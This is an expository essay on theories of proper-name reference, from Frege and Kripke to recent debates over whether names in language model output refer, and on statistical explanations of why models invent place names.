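# What theories of reference imply for detecting names that a language model invents

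## How a proper name comes to refer

Language models sometimes name towns, canyons and hot springs that do not exist, and a reader usually cannot tell such a name from a real one by looking at it. This problem raises an old question in the philosophy of language, which is what ties a name to a thing. A proper name is an expression that people use to stand for one particular thing, as "Madagascar" stands for a large island off the east coast of Africa. That thing is the name's referent, and a name refers when it has one. Philosophers have two main accounts of how a name gets its referent. On one, the name stands for whatever fits the descriptions that people associate with it. On the other, it stands for whatever lies at the start of the chain of use through which people passed the name on.

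Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing, its training text. The model predicts each next word or fragment of a word from what came before, and the developers adjust its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. It produces a place name the same way it produces any other string of letters, and it cannot look the place up unless the developers have attached a search tool.

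### Names and descriptions

People can talk about Napoleon even though nobody alive can point to him. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, Kripke credits Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell with the natural explanation, known as descriptivism. A speaker asked whom she means by "Napoleon" will answer that he was emperor of the French in the early nineteenth century and lost at Waterloo. On this view, the name refers to the one person who fits that description.

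Frege called what a speaker attaches to a name its sense, and he noticed that speakers may attach different senses to the same name. One person may take "Aristotle" to mean Plato's disciple and the teacher of Alexander the Great, another the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. Frege tolerated this variation in everyday language so long as the referent stayed the same. Russell treated ordinary names as shortened descriptions and reserved true naming for things with which a speaker is directly acquainted. In his example, which Sainsbury (2025) recounts in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, someone who never met Bismarck calls him an astute diplomatist and thinks something like "the first chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist".

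A single description can't give the meaning of a name. If "Aristotle" simply meant "the man who taught Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be a tautology, and no historian could find out that it was false. In 1958, John Searle proposed that Aristotle need only have some or other of the properties that people commonly attribute to him. A year later, Peter Strawson described something close to a procedure, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Names* quotes at length. Everyone in a group who uses the name "Socrates" writes down the salient facts about him. We then combine the facts that come up most often and look for the one person of whom a reasonable proportion is true. If half the list fits one man and the other half fits another, there is no plain answer to whether a statement about Socrates is true.

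Whether these philosophers held quite the view that later critics attacked is a matter of dispute. Zvolenszky, in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that Searle did not, and there are similar doubts about Frege. The view itself is clear enough to write down as a rule:

> A name N refers to x if and only if x is the only thing that satisfies all or most of the descriptions that users of N associate with it.

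Kripke compares "most of them" to a vote among shareholders, in which some properties count more than others and a few don't count at all. The name refers to whatever wins the vote. If nothing wins, or two things tie, the name does not refer.

The rule would help people who check names. On this view, asking whether Aristotle existed means asking whether any one Greek philosopher did enough of the things people ascribe to Aristotle. Similarly, one could check whether a canyon exists by collecting what people say about it and looking for a canyon that fits.

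### Ignorance and error

Kripke thought the rule false, and most philosophers of language came to agree with him. Some of his arguments concern what a name means. Aristotle might have died young and taught nobody, so "Aristotle" cannot be a synonym for any list of his achievements. A descriptivist can avoid these arguments by claiming only that the descriptions settle which thing the name stands for, not that they are its meaning. The arguments that matter for detection also count against this weaker claim. Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* groups them as arguments from ignorance and error.

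A passer-by asked about Richard Feynman may say only that he was a physicist or something. That description fits thousands of people, and the passer-by could not tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, so their beliefs do not single out one person. Kripke holds that the passer-by still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman.

The case of error is the best known in the literature. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description, so by the rule, everyone who has ever said "Gödel" with only this description in mind was talking about Schmidt. That seems plainly wrong, because they were talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

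Kripke made up the Schmidt example, but he also gave real ones. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, which Richard Dedekind seems to have found before him (Peano credited him in a footnote). When these people say "Peano", they do not refer to Dedekind. Place names work the same way. If someone's only belief about Sydney is that it is the capital of Australia, he still refers to Sydney and not Canberra when he uses the name, so his belief is false.

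The descriptions associated with a name may also fit nothing at all. Kripke's example is Jonah. He reports that biblical scholars generally believe there was a real prophet of that name behind the story, but regard almost everything in the book as legend, including the journey to Nineveh. If they are right, a name can still have a referent when nothing fits its descriptions. This is a problem for using the descriptivist rule to detect invented names, because a thoroughly false account of a real place would look just like an account of a place that doesn't exist.

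A description theory might instead pair "Gödel" with "the man to whom people attribute the incompleteness proof", which Gödel satisfies whether or not he was a fraud. Kripke first replies that a speaker may be out of date. If everyone else has learned to credit Dedekind with the axioms, then Dedekind is the man to whom people attribute them, but a speaker who missed the news still refers to Peano by "Peano". His second, more fundamental reply is that the description is circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", which attributes it to Gödel only if the name already refers to him. If everyone in the community relied on the community's attributions to settle the referent, the name would never acquire one. Kripke therefore requires that the properties a theory uses to determine a name's referent not depend on the reference they are meant to explain.

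### A chain of use

Kripke explains reference in two steps. First, parents name a baby. Then they talk about her to their friends, other people meet her, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to her because the chain leads back to her, regardless of what the speaker knows about her. This is the causal-historical theory, although Kripke preferred to call it a picture because he doubted that anyone could state exact conditions for reference.

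The chain begins when a name's reference is fixed, which Kripke calls an initial baptism. This can happen by pointing, as when an astronomer points to a star and names it Alpha Centauri. It can also happen by description, as when the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for the man, whoever he was, who had committed a certain series of murders. If Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he named it as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. So the causal-historical theory allows a description to fix a name's reference, but people who learn the name later need not know that description.

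The name then passes from speaker to speaker. In *The links of causal chains*, Kamp (2022) describes how a new user can pick up a name from what he is told, overhears or reads. Kripke also requires that the receiver intend, on learning the name, to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he breaks the chain and starts another. If his friends then learn the aardvark's name from him, they use it to refer to the aardvark, even though a causal path connects their use to the Emperor of the French.

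Kripke acknowledged that even this condition might not be enough. He imagines a teacher who tells a class that George Smith first squared the circle. The teacher has said the first name that came into his head, which happens to be his neighbour's. A causal path runs back to the neighbour, but Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about him.

On this theory, a person who borrows a name can use it to refer even if he forgets or misremembers where he heard it. Suppose he learned "Cicero" from Smith, who was speaking of the Roman orator, but later comes to think he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because the reference depends on where he actually got the name. Michael Devitt, who has done much to develop the theory, writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) that ordinary speakers are likely not to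 know these chains of borrowing.

What a borrower must understand and intend is less settled. Raatikainen reports Devitt's position that borrowing is an intentional act. On this view, the borrower must understand that the sounds or marks are being used as a name and must intend to keep its referent when learning it, but need not renew that intention at every later use. Raatikainen is inclined to require less. He suggests that a rough grasp of how names work may be enough, as long as the hearer does not decide to use the name in a new way. The difference matters little for human speakers, because nearly all of them easily meet both standards.

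On this theory, a use of N refers to x if and only if it traces back, through transmissions of the right kind, to an introduction of N for x. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, quotes a formula much like this from Jessica Pepp. She rejects it, as do several other philosophers influenced by Keith Donnellan, who co-founded the causal approach. The dispute continues, but both sides agree that history matters, since Donnellan also looked to the historical explanation of why a speaker uttered the name.

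Fitting the description associated with a name is neither necessary nor sufficient for being its referent. The case of Jonah shows that it is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, an addendum to *Naming and Necessity* considers the discovery of a real detective whose exploits resembled those of Sherlock Holmes. This would not show that Conan Doyle had been writing about the man, since the resemblance might be a coincidence. One would also have to establish a historical connection between the man and the stories.

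### Madagascar

The best-known objection to Kripke's picture, which Gareth Evans raised in 1973, involves a place name. Michaelson (2022) lays out the reasoning in *The Vagaries of Reference*. In some cases, an unbroken chain of transmissions, each made with the intention to keep the referent, links a present use of a name to the naming of one thing, yet that use refers to something else. The causal-historical theory implies that such cases are impossible, so on this reasoning the theory is false.

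Evans took his example, the name "Madagascar", from an 1898 book on the history of names. According to the book, an earlier form of the name referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report by Malay or Arab sailors and took it to be the name of an island. He meant to use the name as his informants did, and his readers meant to use it as he did. Although nobody decided to change what the name referred to, "Madagascar" now refers only to the island.

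The actual history is more complicated. Michaelson notes that European mapmakers, relying on Polo's book, drew a large island labelled "Madagascar" for a couple of centuries before any European had seen it. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias called the island Saint Lawrence when he reached it around 1500, and the name "Madagascar" came to refer to it some time later. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century. These details don't help Kripke's theory, because the name still changed its reference without anyone intending it to.

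Defenders of the causal theory have replied in several ways. Michaelson allows baptisms that nobody intends, since an utterance can turn out, in light of what follows, to have been the first step in a new practice of naming. In a simplified history where Dias used the name on seeing the island, Michaelson is inclined to treat Dias's use as that first step, because Polo had no contact with the island. Sainsbury denies that any name changed its referent. He holds that Polo tried to join his informants' practice, failed, and unwittingly began a second name with the same spelling. Devitt holds that a name is grounded in its bearer at its baptism and again each time people apply it to the bearer in the bearer's presence. Enough new groundings in the island will outweigh an old one in the mainland.

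Evans's own remedy, in his posthumous *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), was to divide the users of a name into producers, who are in contact with the bearer and can recognise it, and consumers, who have only picked up the name. The name refers to a particular thing because of "the actual pattern of dealings" that the producers have had with it. The producers of "Madagascar" today are people who live on the island, sail to it or survey it, and they use the name for the island. A reader in Oslo who knows the name from an atlas is a consumer. He can refer to the island, but his beliefs and writing about it don't affect what the name stands for.

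The Madagascar objection is less serious for telling real places from invented ones than it first appears. Both places the name might refer to are real, and nobody in the debate thinks it refers to nothing. Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name is still useful here. If a hundred people write travel articles about a hot spring they never visited, they are all consumers, and their articles add no new connection between the name and a spring.

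### The compromise

Descriptivist and causal theories have borrowed from each other. Causal descriptivism keeps the descriptivist rule but puts the causal chain into the description. Speakers associate "Madagascar" with roughly "the place at the origin of the use from which I got this name". The island fits that description however little the speaker knows about it, and Gödel fits the corresponding one even if Schmidt proved the incompleteness theorem.

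Kripke anticipated the attempt to recast his causal account as a description theory. In a footnote he credits Robert Nozick with the remark that a description theory is trivially true if any theory states, in independent terms, the condition for a thing to be a name's referent, because the referent then uniquely satisfies that condition. Kripke replies that this description would be of a completely different sort from anything Frege, Russell or Searle had in mind. Raatikainen adds that a causal description doesn't help at the first naming, when there is no chain yet to describe. Raatikainen also objects that descriptivism seems to require speakers to have such a description at hand each time they use a name, whereas on Kripke's picture it is enough that the chain exists.

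Causal theorists have also conceded a role for description, and nearly every version of their theory keeps enough of it to tell a place from a person. Devitt and Kim Sterelny grant that whoever introduces a name must have some general category in mind, such as animal or material object, which makes their theory partly descriptive. In Evans's example, someone who takes "Anir" to be the name of King Arthur's burial place cannot be using it to refer to Arthur's son.

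The compromise changes almost nothing about how to check names. To find what satisfies "the place at the origin of this use", one has to trace the use, which Kripke's theory also requires.

### What makes a name refer, and evidence that it does

These theories all explain what makes a name refer, but someone building a detector needs evidence that a name refers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that all ascetics have matted hair and nobody else does. Matted hair doesn't make a person an ascetic, but a stranger could use it to pick out the ascetics in a crowd.

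On Sainsbury's view, a speaker can use a name to refer to someone without being in a position to know who that is. He takes from Evans the case of a man who joins a pub conversation about a certain Louis and asks what Louis did next. If the others were discussing Louis XIII, then so is he, though he may have no idea that Louis was a king of France. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, likewise separates what makes a name refer from any requirement that the speaker be able to work out which thing she is thinking of.

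The same goes for a place name on a screen. If its description gives a county, a river and an elevation, and exactly one real canyon matches all of them, that is good evidence that the name refers, even if Kripke is right that the match is not what makes it refer. An old survey that contains the name is a trace of a chain of use, and so is evidence of one. But such traces can be missing, because a hamlet's name may have an unbroken chain of use among its few inhabitants and no written record. Traces can also mislead, as with "Vulcan", Le Verrier's name for a planet that does not exist. A test based on descriptions might therefore work well even though Kripke is right and descriptivism is false, while a test based on chains of use might work badly if the relevant chains seldom leave searchable traces.

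## Whether names copied from training text refer

Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "Madagascar lies off the east coast of Africa". Its training text contains the name many times, nearly always used by people writing about the island. Readers will take the sentence as a true statement about Madagascar. This assumes that the name refers when a model outputs it, which some philosophers deny.

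Most of the philosophers in this debate ask only what the words in a model's output refer to, and leave aside whether the model itself is referring to anything. These questions are separate because a speaker can mean one thing while his words refer to another. For example, a tourist who points at Mont Blanc and calls it "the Matterhorn" means Mont Blanc, but the name he uses refers to a different mountain.

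One reason to doubt that a model's place names refer is that a model trained only on text has had no contact with the places, and nothing in the shape of the letters ties a name to a place. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* recounts a fable that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used to make this point. A superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been ashore, so it cannot connect the word to coconuts. A language model would be in the same position with every place name it outputs.

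### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people wrote the training text using words that already had histories, so it is more than a collection of shapes. They imagine a picnic at which ants in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing.

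Luke found the name "Peano" in a one-sentence article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. It says that Peano proved the result in 1931, which is false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke can't even safely conclude that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", because both logicians might have gone by some other name in their lifetimes. The name in Luke's message still refers to Peano, because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

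Suppose that developers train a model on the same sentence and it outputs the same falsehood. The model has no experience of Peano, but neither has Luke, so lack of experience can't explain why Luke refers to Peano and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. Whether the model refers therefore depends on whether it belongs to such a community. They think appearances suggest that it does, since models converse in ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have a decisive argument.

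The last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages straight from his brain. He eventually writes fairly normal messages, some of them about Peano, and most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being with wants of his own (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!"), and a sceptic may say that this is why he can refer and a model can't.

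Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names that appear in a model's training text, but their reasoning also applies to names that don't. Luke refers to Peano because of one sentence he read. If he had never read it, and the letters "Peano" had simply come into his head, no history would connect them to the logician, and he would no more refer to Peano than the ants do. Likewise, if a model describes "Tarrowby Hot Springs" and nobody has ever used that name for anything, no history connects the name to a place, so the model doesn't refer to one.

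### The missing intention

Ostertag objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a history of use is only part of Kripke's picture. The user of a name must also intend to keep its referent. Without that intention, earlier uses of the name may cause the new one, but they don't pass on their reference to it.

Someone who thinks models can refer could try to show that they do intend to preserve a name's existing reference, or that Kripke was wrong to require this intention. Ostertag accepts that either would remove the obstacle in principle, but he doubts that either can be shown. Mandelkern and Linzen, writing earlier, point out that children refer without ever thinking about speech communities, so the intention can't be elaborate. They suggest that an implicit readiness to go along with the community might be enough, but leave open whether models have even that.

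Ostertag argues against "naive externalism", the view that a word's history is enough on its own to make it refer, though he grants that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly hold it. His argument starts from the principle that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, one has to cite a difference between them. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. "He had untreated syphilis" is a good answer to the question of why John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan don't, provided that they never had untreated syphilis.

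The same kind of question arises about "water". In a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's, the rivers of Twin Earth contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Our word refers to H2O and not to XYZ because people on Earth have dealt with H2O and never with XYZ. But this history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone drank or pointed to also contained oxygen.

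One of the repairs Ostertag tries is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only for pure H2O. But chemists ask for a glass of water like anyone else, and even in the laboratory they use the word more or less strictly depending on how sensitive the experiment is to isotopes. Specifying which of their uses count would mean bringing back the beliefs and discriminating abilities that the theory was meant to do without.

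Place names raise the same difficulty. A captain who names a bay is also in causal contact with a beach, a headland and a stretch of seabed, so causal contact alone doesn't settle which of them he has named. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain reference that way. It is less serious for the narrower claim that models pass on referents that people have already fixed, because whatever made "Madagascar" stand for the whole island, and not for the beach where someone landed, happened among people long before there were language models. Ostertag's point about intentions is harder for the narrower claim to avoid, because it concerns how referents are passed on.

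If he is right about intentions, and models have none, then no name in a model's output refers, whether it is "Madagascar" or "Tarrowby Hot Springs". A detector could still check whether people use the name for a place, which is probably what most readers want to know.

### Design in place of intention

Koch grants the sceptic, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states at all, and argues that the names in their output refer regardless. He distinguishes between when a speaker first borrows a name from others and when she later uses it.

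Koch holds that a name keeps its referent in later uses as long as the speaker does not intend to use it differently, because people use names more or less automatically, without forming a fresh intention each time to follow everyone else. A system without intentions meets that condition trivially. Picking up a name requires more, because something has to ensure that the borrower will continue to use it as others do. In people, this is an intention to use the name for whatever the others use it for. Koch argues that a language model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to apply words as people applied them in the training text.

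Koch thinks Kripke could accept this, because the intention was a safeguard against cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, and a system that cannot decide to give a name to something else doesn't need it. Koch adds that this inability depends on how developers happen to train models, since they could in principle train one to depart from human usage.

Koch also adapts two causal theories that some philosophers prefer to Kripke's. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that people associate with it, and Devitt's theory appeals to the thoughts that lead a speaker to use a name. Both seem to require a mind. Koch follows Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who had proposed stripping such theories of features peculiar to human beings. He suggests that a model has data about which words tend to surround a name, and that these data take the place of the associated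 information. The data come from human writing, so the name refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers associated with it. For "Madagascar" that source is the island, but a model has no such data for a name that no writer used.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts the claim about design. Models represent words as long lists of numbers derived from patterns of co-occurrence, and people don't appear to learn or use words this way. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, apologise, or give a warning, and it is far from clear that a model can do these things with the same words. Green also thinks Koch requires too little of later uses. If a woman used the name "Barack Obama" and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him, even though she never intended to use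 the name in a deviant way.

Koch answers the points about design in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. He had claimed only that developers build models to continue human usage, by whatever means, not that models process language as people do. It also doesn't matter that models can't see, since the causal theory never required speakers to be able to recognise what they name. This seems right for "Madagascar". But the design ensures only that a model's use of a name will not depart from earlier use. "Tarrowby Hot Springs" has no earlier use, so the condition is met trivially and doesn't give the name a referent.

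The rule that a name must come from the training text has one exception. Koch notes that a chatbot could inherit a name and its referent from a user's message, though only for that conversation. If someone from a hamlet that no document mentions types its name, the model's reply can refer to the hamlet because the name came from somebody who already used it.

### Whether grammar is enough

Green offers a simpler argument, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the utterance of words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can still perform one by uttering "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. He has said that the dog barks, or at least produced a sentence with that meaning, whether or not he knows it. Dust that settled on a worktop in the same shapes would not form words, because grammar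 played no part in producing the shapes. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words, including names, have their usual meanings and referents.

Koch replies that Austin's definition still requires the intention, because to utter words *as* belonging to a language is to intend them as words of that language. A speaker who coughs and happens to make a sound just like "go" has not performed a phatic act, however well she knows the grammar.

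His other reply is the part of this exchange closest to the case of an invented place name. Suppose Koch utters a random name, "Buguhajorishka", and somewhere there happens to be a person called that. Koch has never heard of anybody with that name, and no causal path connects him to this person. He has the grammar of English, so on Green's view he should have referred to this person, but he plainly hasn't, because knowing that a word is a noun does not tie it to one thing rather than another.

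The same reasoning applies to places. If a model puts together the name "Tarrowby Hot Springs", and a spring that no text mentions turns out to have that name, the match is a coincidence and the model's output was not about that spring. Green might answer that he meant only that words keep the conventional meanings they already have, which is a fair reading of his paper. But on that reading, his argument also doesn't cover a name that has no convention.

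### Copies and originals

The word "Madagascar" on a photocopied atlas page refers to the island just as the original does, even though the photocopier intended nothing. Words on the copy have derivative reference, meaning they refer only because the words they were copied from refer. This is an attractive way to think about model output because it doesn't rely on minds or communities.

Models write new sentences, and copying words doesn't obviously make a new sentence meaningful. If a machine cut an atlas into single words and shuffled them, it might by luck produce a grammatical sentence containing "Madagascar", but it isn't obvious that the sentence would mean anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, addresses how models differ from such a machine. Mandelkern and Linzen report that, on Lederman and Mahowald's view, models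 are not members of our speech communities but their words refer anyway, because the process that produces them is causally sensitive to whether the data are intelligible. On this account, a new sentence can get its meaning from old words, but a new name has no original to get its meaning from. Lederman and Mahowald recognize this problem and hold that if a model does refer with a name it invented, this can only be because the model intended to.

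Developers can supply the intention for older systems, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. A bank's form letter or an automatic sign at a railway station has a meaning because engineers designed it to put particular data into particular words. Engineers set up a chatbot's training, but they don't decide which names will appear in its answers or what each name will stand for, so no developer meant "Tarrowby Hot Springs" to name anything.

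Cappelen and Dever's more recent work goes much further than adapting old theories. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as Stone and Stojnić describe it, is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić complain that this leaves unexplored what communicative intentions could be in a system whose workings are known. If the thesis is true, models may well satisfy Kripke's condition for "Madagascar". But the thesis doesn't help with borrowing a name that nobody has. If no one else uses "Tarrowby", an intention to use it as others do cannot succeed, whether the speaker is a person or a model.

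Stone and Stojnić (June 2026) argue that words need no intentions behind them, even when people use them. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats. If a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which she meant for her child, the words keep their ordinary meaning, and a nurse who carries out a test can say that he followed them. On their view, an utterance is a use of a particular word because of the process that selected it and a causal chain linking the selected item to the coining of the word. English has one "racket" for tennis, which goes back to Arabic, and another for noise. Training separates a model's representations of the two because different words occur around them. When the model later outputs one of them, it has selected an item with the right history, so the output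 is that word and has its usual meaning. They compare this to a chess program, whose output counts as moves in chess although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

These examples are good evidence against requiring an intention every time somebody uses a word, but weaker evidence against requiring one when somebody learns it. The doctor and the cat expert had learned their words in the normal way, presumably with whatever intentions Kripke thought necessary, before they made their slips. To explain how a model acquires a name, one still has to accept either Koch's point about design or Stone and Stojnić's view that a causal chain through the right kind of processing is enough. Either seems reasonable for a name that occurs very often in the training text.

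"Tarrowby Hot Springs" cannot inherit a referent through a chain going back to the name's coining, because if the name was coined at all, it was coined in the model's output. Stone and Stojnić accordingly treat the meaning of new names separately, as depending on the circumstances in which someone introduces them.

People talking about chatbots often take for granted that names in the output can refer. The columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days, and he reported that it found almost a dozen, all of them real. In calling the camps real, he matched names in the output to things in the world. People who complain about fabricated sources make the same assumption, since their complaint makes sense only if the names in a better answer would have referred.

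### One mention or many

Luke needed to read only one sentence to inherit a name, but *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that a name must occur a good deal more often in the training text before a model can inherit it.

Rhee accepts that reference can travel through text, but thinks that a bare chain of use leaves out how a model uses what it inherits. Paris affects the people who live in it, visit it and govern it. They write about it, their writing goes into the training data, and training turns regularities in the data into numerical settings that affect the model's output. This process preserves a "referential profile", a network of relations that connects "Paris" with France, the Louvre and the Seine, and keeps it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls the resulting reference derivative and does not credit models with human understanding.

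Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge, so the pattern affected the output and did not merely accompany the name. This shows that a model can treat a name of several words as a unit with its own associations, but not that the unit refers, because a model could presumably form a similar pattern for a fictional place such as Atlantis.

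On Rhee's account, a relation that occurs only once in the training text is not enough to form a durable profile. This matters a good deal for place names, since many hamlets and springs probably appear only once or twice in any collection of text. Suppose one old survey in the training text mentions a creek, and a model later outputs the creek's name. If the survey contributed to the output, the name has a history and may well refer to the creek, just as "Peano" refers to Peano when Luke uses it. But if the mention left no usable trace, and the model arrived at the same letters by combining common parts of place names, the match is an accident, as with "Buguhajorishka". So a name inherits its reference only if its earlier use in the training text helped to produce the later one.

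Rhee does not discuss invented names specifically, but suggests that many false outputs come from activating or recombining the wrong structure. A model might output "Tarrowby Hot Springs" by drawing on profiles of dozens of real springs. None of these profiles is of Tarrowby, and there is no reason to think the name refers to one of the real springs rather than another.

### A name that nobody has used

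All of these arguments for reference start from an earlier use of the name. They disagree about what connects a model to that use: membership in a community, the design of the system, sensitivity to intelligible text, or the selection of a stored word. But a name can inherit a referent only from an earlier use that had one, and an invented name has no earlier use for the supposed place. It therefore inherits no referent, however the connection is explained.

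An invented name can appear alongside names that refer. In "Tarrowby Hot Springs lies north of Elko, Nevada", the words "hot" and "springs" have their ordinary meanings, and "Elko" and "Nevada" refer to a real city and a real state if any names in model output do. From these inherited meanings, a reader can learn what kind of place the sentence describes and get a fairly definite idea of where to look for it, but it doesn't follow that "Tarrowby Hot Springs" refers to anything.

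It is harder to say what a name refers to when its spelling is familiar. Suppose a model describes a fishing hamlet called "Aberdeen" in a county that has no such place. Because the training text often uses the word for real towns, one could say that the model has made a false statement about a real Aberdeen, as in the cases of Luke and Peano, or that it has invented a hamlet and given it an existing name. With a person, we would ask where he had heard of the place and what he meant. Koch's argument seems to favour the first description, since a system without intentions cannot decide to use an old spelling as a new name. Green allows that when a training text contains two Aristotles, the philosopher and the shipping magnate, context will sometimes show which one a model's output concerns, and sometimes there will be no fact of the matter. That may be the most one can say about some uses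 of "Aberdeen", though the hamlet does not exist on any of these views.

An invented name might still refer, because on Kripke's theory a name's first use gets its referent from a baptism, not from a chain of earlier uses. Koch thinks a model without senses cannot baptise anything by pointing. He allows that it could in principle introduce a name by description, and that its users could then adopt it, but he sets this possibility aside to focus on names already in use.

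## How a model invents a place name, and whether the new name refers

A language model invents a town's name the same way it produces any other text. It adds fragments of text one after another, and they happen to form a name that nobody has used.

The fragments are often smaller than words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as four pieces, D, EEP, SEE and K. A very common name may be a single piece, but a rare one usually takes several, and a model can join pieces in a new order. It could produce "Tarrowby" from "Tar", "row" and "by". English village names often end in "-by", so the last piece is a reasonable continuation of the first two.

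Whole words combine in the same way. Many place names join a specific part, such as "Weldborough", to a generic part that gives the kind of place, such as "Hot Springs". Suppose a model's training text names 200 towns in some region, and twelve of them have hot springs named after them. The pattern allows 200 such names, but 188 of them refer to nothing. A model that has learned the pattern well, but has no firm record of which twelve towns have springs, will often output one of those 188 names, all of which combine real words in a real pattern.

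Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built a very simple model that makes errors of this type. They trained it on 10,000 true records from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The model chose each entry based only on the one before it, so it could produce a false record even when each adjacent pair came from a true one. For example, it could pair an actor with a real co-star, then pair the co-star with a film the co-star made without the first actor. Current language models use far more of the preceding text, which makes such errors rarer, but they also learn which parts go together rather than a list of permitted combinations.

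A model that predicts text well can still invent things. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because the person typing knows what the woman ate. If a model writes the whole sentence unaided, every word may be just as good a prediction, but the lunch almost certainly never happened.

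### Places that come up only once

We can partly estimate how often a model will invent a place name by using a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a collection of travel writing contains 10,000 mentions of places, and 1,500 of them are the only mention of that place, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 15% of further mentions (1,500 divided by 10,000) will be of places that the collection doesn't contain.

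To see why, we can pick one of the 10,000 mentions at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its place is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when this was the place's only mention, and the chance of that is 15%. This 15% is a share of mentions. If the collection names 3,000 places, half of those places appear only once, but famous places account for most of the mentions, so the next mention is still fairly unlikely to name a place that hasn't appeared before.

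Kalai and Vempala used the estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements. They assumed conditions that favor the model, in which every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one of the facts at issue, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone infer from the training text which unseen statements are true.

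Their main condition is that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the pieces of information it outputs with a given probability appear with that same probability, on average, in the kind of writing it learned from.

A calibrated model trained on the travel writing would devote about 15% of its output to places that are not in it, because that is how often new places come up. But it can't tell which unseen names belong to real places, and there are vastly more names that belong to none. Nearly all of the 15% therefore goes to places that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

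> rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. If each mention in the example counts as a document, the last term is 7 percentage points. If there are 100,000 possible false names for each real one, the term before it is 0.3 points. A perfectly calibrated model would then name an unreal place at least 7.7% of the time. With a million mentions and the same share of places seen once, the minimum rises to 14%.

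Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on their film records. They varied how often each record was repeated, which raised the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100%, and the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate below 100% is expected because miscalibration increased at the same time, and the formula subtracts it. They also deliberately made models worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and false output fell by up to 40%. Both results suggest that the theory is right about a cause of false output.

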